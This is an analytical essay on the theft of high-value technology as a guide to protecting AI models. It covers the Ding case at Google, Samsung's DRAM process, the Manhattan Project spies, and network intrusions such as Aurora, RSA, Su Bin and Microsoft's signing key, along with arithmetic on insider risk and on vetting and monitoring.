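Google nearly caught Ding in early December, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. An investigator questioned him by video while he was in China. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation, and it suspended his access within hours. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024,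 the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing. Google's monitoring had missed nearly all of the uploads for 19 months, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Judge Chhabria threw out the economic espionage counts in August, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, MLex). Ding is appealing his conviction. The State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

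No state directed this theft. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding was courting state-owned companies as investors and customers by then, but the uploads at issue had ended that spring. In an earlier order, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

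Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anybody, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. Nobody has shown that the information reached a state or that anyone built anything with it. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case should still worry anyone guarding AI technology, because a disorganised amateur took 14,000 pages from one of the world's most technically capable companies, and a trained agent would not have advertised it on a stage as Ding did.

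### Samsung's memory-chip process

In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of Samsung's process for making DRAM, the main working memory in computers, to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, developing that generation of chips. The prosecutors allege that before leaving to join CXMT, one researcher copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, a method that upload-monitoring software would not detect.

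Prosecutors say that CXMT used the stolen process and was mass-producing this class of memory by 2023. In a related case, a Seoul court had already sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025. Moving to a rival is usually lawful, and CXMT could have learned a good deal from its new engineers without any notes. Whether this counts as theft by a state depends on whether one treats CXMT, which began with heavy funding from a Chinese local government, as part of the state. Prosecutors describe a company that went after a competitor's process, and their charges do not depend on an official having ordered it.

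### The arithmetic of headcount

The more people have access to a secret, the more likely at least one of them will betray it. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with n as the number of people and p as each person's independent chance of being compromised.

The AI 2027 security forecast, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes a p of 0.5%, based on the Manhattan Project. The result depends heavily on that assumption.

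| Chance that each person is compromised | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Estimates of p from the Manhattan Project vary widely depending on whom one counts. Historians have identified four people who spied for the Soviet Union at the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. If one counts only the scientists and technicians who knew something worth stealing, perhaps 800 people, the rate is 0.5%. But several thousand people worked at Los Alamos, and among 5,000 the rate is 0.08%. The whole project employed well over 100,000 people, so a rate of 0.5% would mean more than 500 spies, far more than anyone has found.

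Herbig's data suggest a much lower rate. Of the Americans known to have begun spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a security clearance at the time. More than four million Americans held one towards the end of that period, so the known spies were about one in 100,000 clearance holders, the bottom row of the table. A true rate of 0.5% would mean 20,000 spies among them, or more than 500 for every known one, which is very hard to believe. But most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign state would make a special effort to get, while the staff of a leading AI company might all be worth approaching. The rate for such staff is probably well above one in 100,000, and could plausibly be as high as 0.5%.

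The 0.5% also needs a time period. The wartime project lasted about three years. If the chance were 0.5% a year instead, the risk for 100 people over five years would be 92%, not 39%.

People are also not independent of one another. Of the 27 most recent recruits in Herbig's data, 11 came in through a friend or relative. Marta Velazquez, who was spying for Cuba, recruited her fellow student Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. If people turned only in pairs, and each of 50 pairs had a 0.5% chance of turning, a group of 100 would have a 22% chance of containing any spies, although the expected number of spies would be the same as before.

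Uncertainty about p also matters. If p is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.95%, its average is still 0.5%, but the risk for 1,000 people is about 70% rather than the 99% in the table.

The evidence neither supports nor rules out the guess of 0.5%, so quoting 99% for a company with 1,000 insiders gives a false sense of precision. At least one spy is more likely than not if p is above about 0.07% for a group of 1,000 people, or about 0.7% for a group of 100. Cutting the number of people with access therefore reduces the risk whatever the true rate is, without anyone having to guess who the spy might be.

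A compromised person still has to copy the material and deliver it. If 72% succeed, as in the most recent group Herbig studied, the chance that a group of 100 people loses something falls from 39% to 30%. For 1,000 people, it falls only from 99% to 97%.

### What vetting and monitoring catch

About two-thirds of the 209 people in Herbig's data held a security clearance when they began to spy. They had already passed a government background check, so vetting alone misses some people. The data don't show how well vetting works overall, because they leave out anyone it turned away or deterred from applying.

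One reason checks miss insiders is that some people develop a motive only after they are checked. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was unhappy with the terms of his retirement in 1989 and left with classified documents about Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes. He later offered them for $100,000 in an FBI sting. Other insiders prepare for the checks. Velazquez and Montes travelled to Cuba in 1985, early in their careers, and practised taking polygraph tests as part of their training there.

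Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose that five of 1,000 employees are spies, and that a test catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 50 innocent people, and it will clear the fifth spy. Anyone it flags has roughly a one in 13 chance of being a spy. That chance justifies a closer look at the person, but not firing them.

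Monitoring software has the same problem on a larger scale. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them would raise 60 false alarms a day. Pasting the text into Notes also made Ding's copies harder to spot. A member of Google's security team testified that it had removed the authors' identifiers and the internal folder names that the software relied on.

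Google had other clues. Ding's laptop was connecting from China while his badge was being used in California, but no system compared the two. The investigator who questioned him in December accepted his word that he had deleted the files. Better monitoring would probably have caught Ding, who was careless, and might have caught a more careful person sooner. It would not have detected the handwritten notes in the Samsung case or information an engineer remembered. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began to spy, ten relied on their memory of classified information they had seen earlier.

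### The China Initiative and screening by origin

China is the beneficiary in most of the recorded American cases, so some people conclude that employers and investigators should look harder at people of Chinese origin. The closest the United States has come to this in recent years was the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It brought prosecutions, including for hacking and trade secret theft, but did not set hiring rules. Its most disputed cases were against academics accused of hiding their links to Chinese institutions.

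The department argued that such concealment reflected a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything, the American Institute of Physics reported. This argument has some merit. Xu Yanjun's approach to the GE engineer began with a university invitation, and an employer or funder who doesn't know about a foreign tie cannot judge the risk. Critics replied that the department was aggressively prosecuting people who had no bad intent and had, at worst, made minor administrative mistakes.

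Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of defrauding NASA by not disclosing his work with a Chinese university. The jury could not reach a verdict in June 2021. The judge then acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI had been under orders to look for Chinese economic espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

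Prosecutors also dropped visa fraud charges against several Chinese researchers in July 2021. In January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor they had accused of hiding ties to China. The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the official who closed it, said he had found no evidence of bias in its prosecutions, but that its name and its grouping of cases had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He said the department would use other means to keep pursuing Chinese espionage.

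These failures are evidence against prosecuting people for poor paperwork. They don't settle whether screening by origin would prevent thefts, but a simple calculation suggests it would achieve little. Suppose a company has 1,000 people with access, 200 of them of Chinese origin, and each of those 200 has a 2% chance of being compromised, against 0.5% for each of the others. No data establish such a gap, and assuming one favours screening. If the company removed all 200, it would on average lose 196 loyal employees to get rid of four spies. The chance of at least one spy among the remaining 800 would still be 98%.

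A foreign intelligence service can also get past such a rule by recruiting people the rule allows. Bergersen and Fondren, whose information went to China, were American military veterans. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked for the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. He had changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

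People's actions are much better evidence of theft than their national origin. Ding had accepted a job at another company, founded his own and moved thousands of pages to a private account. An employer can check for each of these without considering where an employee was born. Suspecting people because of their origin also drives away people who would have stayed. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer who had trained in the United States, left for China in 1955, after the American authorities accused him of being a communist and revoked his clearance. He then helped China develop its first satellite and its intercontinental ballistic missiles.

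## The theft of the atomic bomb design

During the Second World War, a handful of insiders at the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union the design of the most advanced American bomb. Historians have unusually good evidence about this theft, including decrypted Soviet cables, confessions and a former officer's notes from the KGB archives. The bomb was a crown-jewel technology. The Soviet Union also counts as a determined state, even setting aside the theft's success. In a decree signed in August 1945, Stalin told Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, to organise intelligence work abroad on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, according to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

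### Two ways to set off a bomb

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. This chain reaction keeps going only if there is a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass. But a lump that merely reaches critical mass heats up, expands and stops reacting before most of it has split. A bomb therefore has to bring the material together very quickly.

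The gun-type bomb, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a critical mass. The design is simple, but the fuel is hard to get because less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it took enormous plants. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor makes it from ordinary uranium and chemists can then extract it. But plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons that start the reaction before a gun can fully bring the pieces together, so the gun design doesn't work with it.

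The implosion bomb, which the United States dropped on Nagasaki, surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from all sides. Neutrons travel a shorter distance between collisions in denser metal, so a chain reaction needs less plutonium. The critical mass is proportional to 1/density², so squeezing the ball to twice its density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, and a ball that was too small to explode becomes big enough. Squeezing it evenly is difficult, and Los Alamos did this with explosive lenses, charges shaped to focus the blast inwards.

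The stolen implosion design was especially valuable to the Soviet Union because it weakened the Western allies' plan to prevent a Soviet bomb by cornering the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from the Soviets' poorer ore would have been slow and expensive, but that ore was good enough for making plutonium, which the implosion design used.

### Who gave what

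The first leaks came from Britain. The British secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and within days an informant in the civil service told the Soviets, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a trick to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Stalin was sceptical too.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, offered his help to Soviet intelligence when he learned what his war work was for. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of separating uranium-235 that later proved the best. He was at Los Alamos from that August until June 1946. He told the Soviets how implosion worked and gave them a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) digest of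 the historian David Holloway's work. In September 1945 he also reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. A month later Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

In 1944, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached a Soviet representative in New York. He thought the Soviet Union needed to keep up with the bomb's development so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Hall gave Moscow a second account of the implosion design and information on separating uranium.

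David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made moulds for the explosive lenses. He supplied sketches, a diagram of the bomb and part of its triggering mechanism, along with the names of colleagues who might agree to spy. His sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, had helped recruit him. *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, a 1951 report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, ranks him well below Fuchs because he lacked the training to supply a formula the Soviets wanted. When a courier proposed visiting him again, the courier's Soviet superior said it wasn't worth the trouble. Greenglass may still have passed on practical details about the lenses that a theorist like Fuchs would have missed.

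Several others helped. The engineer Russell McNutt supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over a written report and tiny samples of uranium. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb's design from 1944 to 1946. Historians identified him as a spy only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

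The spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, enough to cover detailed engineering as well as basic ideas, but Moscow had to decide whether to believe it. Two accounts of implosion from people who were not working together made a hoax much less likely. If Moscow had put the chance that any one source was feeding it false information at 10%, the chance that two independent sources were both doing so would have been 1%. The risk would have been higher if the FBI could have been controlling both. Being able to compare two sources mattered a great deal to the Soviet project's leaders, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

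### Why security failed

The project needed scientists it couldn't properly vet. Fuchs arrived with a British team, and the US Army, which ran the project, accepted Britain's written assurance that he was trustworthy. The British government had known since 1941 that German police reports described him as a communist, but had no way to check them. The committee thought the pressures of the wartime partnership with Britain and Canada were probably the biggest single reason for the security failures. Almost all the American scientists believed that excluding the British and Canadians would have delayed the bomb considerably.

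Responsibility for catching spies was also divided. The Army vetted the project's staff, and the FBI had no responsibility for investigating them until 1947. The FBI and Army intelligence were hostile to each other.

Compartmentation, the practice of telling people only what they need for their own job, worked better elsewhere in the project than at Los Alamos. The committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people who worked on the bomb in the three countries could have given the Soviets sweeping and vital information. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists discuss problems across groups because it sped up the work. Even Greenglass learned things far beyond his duties, and as far as the committee could tell, nobody withheld any information about the laboratory's weapons from Fuchs.

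The project's leaders also had bigger concerns than Soviet spies. They were trying to keep the bomb secret from Germany and Japan too, which meant guarding against careless talk by every employee instead of focusing on the few who knew the most. General Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's cost and cut off its funding. He later said that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on rooting out disloyalty. Watching for rule-breakers wouldn't have caught Fuchs, who was known for following security rules scrupulously.

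### Venona

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs years later in a project known as Venona. Soviet clerks enciphered their cables by turning each message into numbers and adding random numbers from a pad. Such a cipher is unbreakable if nobody uses the same random numbers twice, but the Soviets had printed some pages of their wartime pads more than once. If two messages, m₁ and m₂, both use the random numbers k, then subtracting one enciphered message from the other gives

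(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

The random numbers cancel out, leaving a difference that codebreakers can try to work out from common words and phrases.

The cables referred to spies by code name, so investigators had to match the details about a spy in a message to a person's career and movements. FBI and British investigators identified "Rest" as Fuchs in August 1949, according to a secret summary by the codebreakers' agency, AFSA (1950). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on the 29th of that month.

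Fuchs confessed in early 1950 after several interviews with a British investigator, who didn't reveal that the evidence came from decrypted cables. His description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass. Hall did not confess, and the US government couldn't prosecute him without revealing that it was reading Soviet cables, so it let him go. The public learned of his spying only in 1995, when the government released the decrypted cables.

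AFSA wrote in August 1950 that the FBI had identified and arrested all the ring's major figures, but Hall was still free. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy left both Hall and Seborer off its 1951 list of people known to have betrayed atomic secrets, so a count based on that list would have missed two of the four spies now known to have been at Los Alamos.

### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union would very probably have built a bomb without spies, because it already had excellent nuclear physicists. Holloway thinks it could have had one by 1951 or 1952, which would mean the theft saved about two to three years. In 1951 the committee estimated that the theft saved at least 18 months, because the Soviets could skip many of the Americans' mistakes, such as building three kinds of uranium-235 plant before learning which worked best. The Federation of American Scientists (1994)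 cites estimates of about two years, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) gives six months to two years.

Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), from the Soviet programme's successor institute, estimate in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that the intelligence saved the programme about a year. They say it would have been useless without further work by Soviet physicists. They have an institutional interest in crediting the physicists, as did Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that spies had made the Soviet bomb and suggested that some former intelligence officers had exaggerated their part.

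The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the theft saved any time. Soviet scientists put a lot of work into checking and rechecking the stolen data, though he accepts that the data spared them much uncertainty. Checking a design is probably faster than inventing one, so the theft seems likely to have saved some time. None of these estimates comes from a detailed model of how the programme would have gone without spies, and they vary too widely to justify a precise figure.

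The best argument that the theft saved little time is that Soviet physicists had information long before they had enough uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, told Beria in September 1944 that he had spent a month studying 3,000 new pages on the foreign work. In the same letter he called the supply of raw materials particularly poor. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that his laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide by May 1945. His first research reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for producing plutonium in quantity would need 150. That spring the mines in Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried some of the ore down from the mountains.

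Germany supplied much of the missing uranium. After its defeat, Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had stored uranium in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a tannery. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the search teams had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium compounds. Oleynikov concludes that this was enough to start both reactors. Shamberg puts the find at only about 100 tons, enough for the research reactor but not also for the production reactor's first load. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved a year.

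Even with the uranium, the Soviets had to build an industry to turn it into plutonium. They achieved their first chain reaction in December 1946, but their production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. By then they had had a detailed plan of the bomb for three years. The bomb they tested in August 1949 was an exact copy of the American implosion design, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive.

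A bomb needs both fuel and a working design, so the date of the test depends on whichever is ready last. Suppose the fuel would have been ready in mid-1949 anyway. Stealing a design then saved two years if Soviet physicists would have needed until 1951 to produce a reliable one themselves, but no time if they would have had one by 1949. This calculation leaves out the effect of espionage on the fuel. Kurchatov chose the plutonium route in 1943, after he had begun reading intelligence reports, and spies also supplied data on plutonium and reactors. The estimated year saved by German uranium can't simply be added to the time saved by spying, because speeding up one part of the programme helps only if the other parts are ready.

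### One case is a weak base rate

If we count by technology, the Manhattan Project is a single case, in which the design was stolen. A success rate of only 20% would still produce that result one time in five. The case is also famous partly because the theft succeeded, so choosing it as an example introduces selection bias.

The theft was unusual in some ways, since the Soviet Union was an ally and communism had many sincere followers among the scientists the project needed. The same security system largely kept the secret from Germany and Japan, so the project's record is better if each country's attempt to get the bomb counts as one case. But there is little evidence that either country made an effort comparable to the Soviet Union's.

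It's also hard to know how much security improved after the war. The committee said in 1951 that nobody was known to have successfully spied on the American atomic programme since 1946. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the committee's list of spies had missed two who worked at Los Alamos during the war. The case shows that a state can steal a top-priority secret with help from only a few insiders, if they know enough.

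### Assadi's lessons for AI

Guive Assadi studied nuclear espionage for lessons about AI. He expects some people to spy on AI projects out of nationalism, or because they believe in open-source software and oppose secrecy. Money may matter more than it did at Los Alamos, because private companies do most AI research and the penalties for stealing from them are lower. He also argues that controls on information and on materials can reinforce each other. A country trying to limit a rival's supply of AI chips could undermine that effort if it lets the rival steal a way to manage with fewer or worse chips, much as the implosion design helped the Soviets get around the shortage of good ore.

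Assadi thinks AI espionage would probably raise the risk of a catastrophe by shrinking the leader's advantage and increasing hostility between rivals. Getting a technology even slightly sooner can also matter. He notes that Stalin backed the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. But Assadi doesn't recommend secrecy without limit, because it could make AI systems harder for outsiders to understand, and strict background checks could drive researchers from careful companies to less careful ones.

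Assadi's most distinctive claim is that spying matters less if AI progress comes mainly from scale, meaning bigger models trained with more computing power. A spy can easily pass on a simple idea, but it is of little use to a rival that lacks the chips. Kurchatov's position in 1944 supports this, since he had thousands of pages of secrets but hardly any uranium. Assadi allows for exceptions, because making a large system work takes many engineering details that spies could also steal.

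Assadi was writing about ideas and know-how, however, not copied model weights. Suppose developing a model costs 10 units for algorithmic insights and 90 for the computing power to train it. Stealing the insights saves a rival at most 10 units, whereas stealing the weights saves it the 90 units of training and the work of finding the insights needed to produce that model, though it may not learn what those insights were. If progress depends more on scale and the split is 1 to 99, stealing the insights saves almost nothing, while stealing the weights still saves nearly everything. Assadi's conclusion is therefore reversed for weights, because the more of a model's cost goes into training, the larger the share of it a thief avoids.

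The material for a bomb took expensive industrial work to produce, and the atomic spies had no way to steal enough of it. Alan Nunn May passed the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but a bomb needs kilograms, and uranium can't be copied. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole trained model, though it would fall behind as the developer trained better ones.

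## Theft by network intrusion

The atomic spies had to work inside the Manhattan Project or recruit someone who did. A hacker can work from another country, out of reach of the victim's police, and can try again the day after a failure. Hacking accounts for nearly half of the incidents on CSIS's list of Chinese espionage.

### How an intrusion runs

An attacker may get in by tricking an employee into opening a harmful file, exploiting a flaw in software that faces the internet, or breaking into a supplier whose computers connect to the target's. The first machine they reach seldom holds the files they want, so they search it for passwords and other credentials that let them log in to other machines as staff. Then they learn the network's layout, find the files and copy them out, often through computers in third countries that hide where the data is going.

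Much of what intruders do looks like ordinary work, so defenders are often slow to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the intrusions Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Some intruders lasted nearly 400 days by hiding in network equipment, such as routers, that security software usually can't monitor. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover an intruder like that, they have deleted the record of how the intruder got in.

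An intruder with 122 days can copy 65 gigabytes at a steady rate of about 6 kilobytes a second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A company that watches only for sudden large transfers would miss the copying.

The median of 122 days also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered. If a fifth of espionage intrusions are never discovered, the median for all of them is the time defenders take to find 62.5% of the ones they ever find (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is longer than 122 days. If more than half are never discovered, the typical intrusion is one that nobody finds. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, thought its cyber division knew of perhaps 10% or less of such intrusions (Sciutto, 2019, *The Shadow War*). His figure can only be a guess, but he had seen the intelligence.

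### Google and Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that intruders from China were in its corporate network, which it announced the following month in *A new approach to China* (Drummond, 2010). The intruders had sent an employee in China an instant message with a link to a malicious website. From that employee's computer, they reached the machines of software developers at Google's headquarters and then stole the source code of the company's password system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*.

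The system, code-named Gaia, controlled access to most of Google's services. The raid on it took less than two days, and the intruders don't seem to have taken any users' passwords, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System*. The source code could still have helped them find weaknesses that Google didn't know about. Current and former officials told reporters that the intruders also got into a database with information on court orders for surveillance of Gmail accounts (The Japan Times, 2013). China could have learned from it which of its agents the United States was watching, though it is unclear how much the hackers found out.

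More than twenty other American companies were victims of the same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that, while investigating the attack, the company also found evidence that outsiders had been reading the email of dozens of human rights activists. They had probably gained access by tricking the activists or infecting their computers, so those cases are not evidence about Google's defences.

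Google was the only victim of the Aurora attack that both confirmed it and publicly blamed China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Aurora could therefore count as one theft or as more than twenty, and there is no public account of what most of the other companies lost.

### RSA and Lockheed Martin

RSA, an American security company, makes SecurID tokens, small devices that show a constantly changing code. Employees type in the code along with a password, so a stolen password alone won't let an intruder in. Each token holds a secret number s and calculates its code from s and the time t:

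code = f(s, t)

The employer's server holds a copy of s and does the same calculation. Anyone else who has s can produce the right code without the token, but to log in, they still need to know whose token it is and that person's password.

In March 2011, RSA (2011) told customers that it had detected an attack in progress, but that the intruders had already taken information about SecurID, its system of tokens that generate login codes. RSA did not say exactly what it had lost, but said it was confident that the information could not by itself enable a successful direct attack on a customer. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the intruders stole the secret keys used to generate the codes, at a time when tens of millions of people used the tokens. General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, blamed China and dated the theft to early March, according to Breaking Defense (2012). The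 intruders therefore probably spent days or weeks inside RSA before it noticed them, rather than months.

The intruders were after RSA's customers. RSA confirmed in June that someone had used the stolen data in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed told Dark Reading that its own security centre had detected and stopped the intrusion (*RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*). SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that some experts doubted the company was disclosing everything. General Keith B. Alexander told the Senate that intruders had breached the systems of some users of RSA's SecurID tokens outside the Defense Department (*Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, 2012). This suggests that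 either Lockheed's account was incomplete or there were other victims.

By Lockheed's account, the campaign succeeded against RSA and failed against Lockheed. A count of stolen technologies would not include it, because nobody has shown that the attackers got any weapons data from Lockheed. The case also shows that defenders can make stolen keys useless by replacing them, which they cannot do with a stolen aircraft design. The Defense Department replaced all its RSA tokens, and Alexander said the department had seen no related intrusions.

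### Su Bin and the aircraft data

From October 2008 to March 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, worked with two Chinese military officers to steal American aircraft data. Su chose which companies to attack. One officer broke into their networks and emailed him lists of files, and Su marked the ones worth taking and translated some into Chinese. The group wrote reports on its results for a department of the Chinese army's General Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

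The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes one list of files that ran to 1,467 pages, from which Su picked out 146 files and folders. A hacker who doesn't understand aircraft would have to copy far more, with a greater risk of someone noticing.

Their biggest target was the C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing. The hackers claimed to have entered Boeing's network in January 2010 and taken 65 gigabytes of data in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders, according to Softpedia. (The sentencing document mentions 85,000 files, which may be a mix-up with the number of folders.) The hackers described a network of about 10,000 machines with firewalls and intrusion detection systems. They said the C-17 files were on a secret part of the network that was normally physically isolated and connected only when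 project staff entered a code, according to Defense News's (2016) account of the FBI's complaint.

If the hackers' account is accurate, they beat a serious defence. But they were describing their own work to people who might reward them for it, and an FBI agent warned that they could have exaggerated their success, according to Security Affairs. SC Magazine's *The long and winding road* reported that Boeing denied anyone had successfully compromised its networks. Su's guilty plea and the stolen documents in his emails are strong evidence of a theft, but its size is less certain.

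The group took much less data on the fighters. The Register (2016) puts the F-22 data at about 220 megabytes, less than 1% of the C-17 haul. The F-22 data included a training presentation on the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the aircraft. The F-35 material included a valuable flight test plan that had taken skilled staff nearly 60,000 hours to produce, but the plan describes how to test an F-35, not how to build one.

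The hackers had been inside Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered them, according to Sciutto. FBI analysts traced them through computers in several countries to Su, and Canadian police arrested him in 2014. An American judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Much of the stolen material was not classified, but taken together, it helped China reverse-engineer many aircraft components, according to Kidwell in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. American military officials told Sciutto that the Chinese transport and fighter that resemble the stolen designs were poor copies at best.

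### The Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, the company's identity system issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server then checks the signature instead of requiring the password again. Anyone who has the key can forge passes for other people's accounts.

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. The group could have read almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, but it selectively broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group had access to some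 mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023. Its security staff had written their own rule to detect unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium service and few other victims had bought. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the hackers immediately tried to get back in by phishing.

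The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it changed these keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

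Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, but nine months later it still didn't know. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised this was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024. Microsoft suspects a link to an intrusion in 2021, when the same group entered its network through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought. If the group got the key then, it may have had it for nearly two years before anyone noticed, far longer than the weeks it spent stealing email.

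Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to both Aurora and the RSA theft. If they are right, people connected with one group targeted login systems for about 14 years. That is good evidence of determination, but it means the three cases are not independent, which makes them less useful for estimating a base rate. The cases are also known because they succeeded, and there is no record of how often the group failed in between.

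### What hackers got from the F-35

In April 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, mainly by getting into contractors' networks. Officials told the paper that the most sensitive material, including data on flight controls and sensors, was on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed said it knew of no breach of classified information.

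In January 2015, *Der Spiegel* published an NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden, that gave more detail. It listed what Chinese hackers had acquired, including the number and type of modules in the F-35's radar and the engine's methods of cooling gases. The Pentagon replied that classified F-35 data remained secure. Both statements can be true, because unclassified files on a military aircraft can contain a lot of engineering detail. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had told senators in 2013 that he was confident classified information was protected but not at all confident that unclassified information was. He thought such thefts saved rivals time and money.

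Small suppliers were an especially weak point. In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian engineering firm with about 50 employees. The intruder had been in the network for months, and some of the firm's systems still had default passwords. The data was export-controlled but not classified. The Australian government did not say who was responsible.

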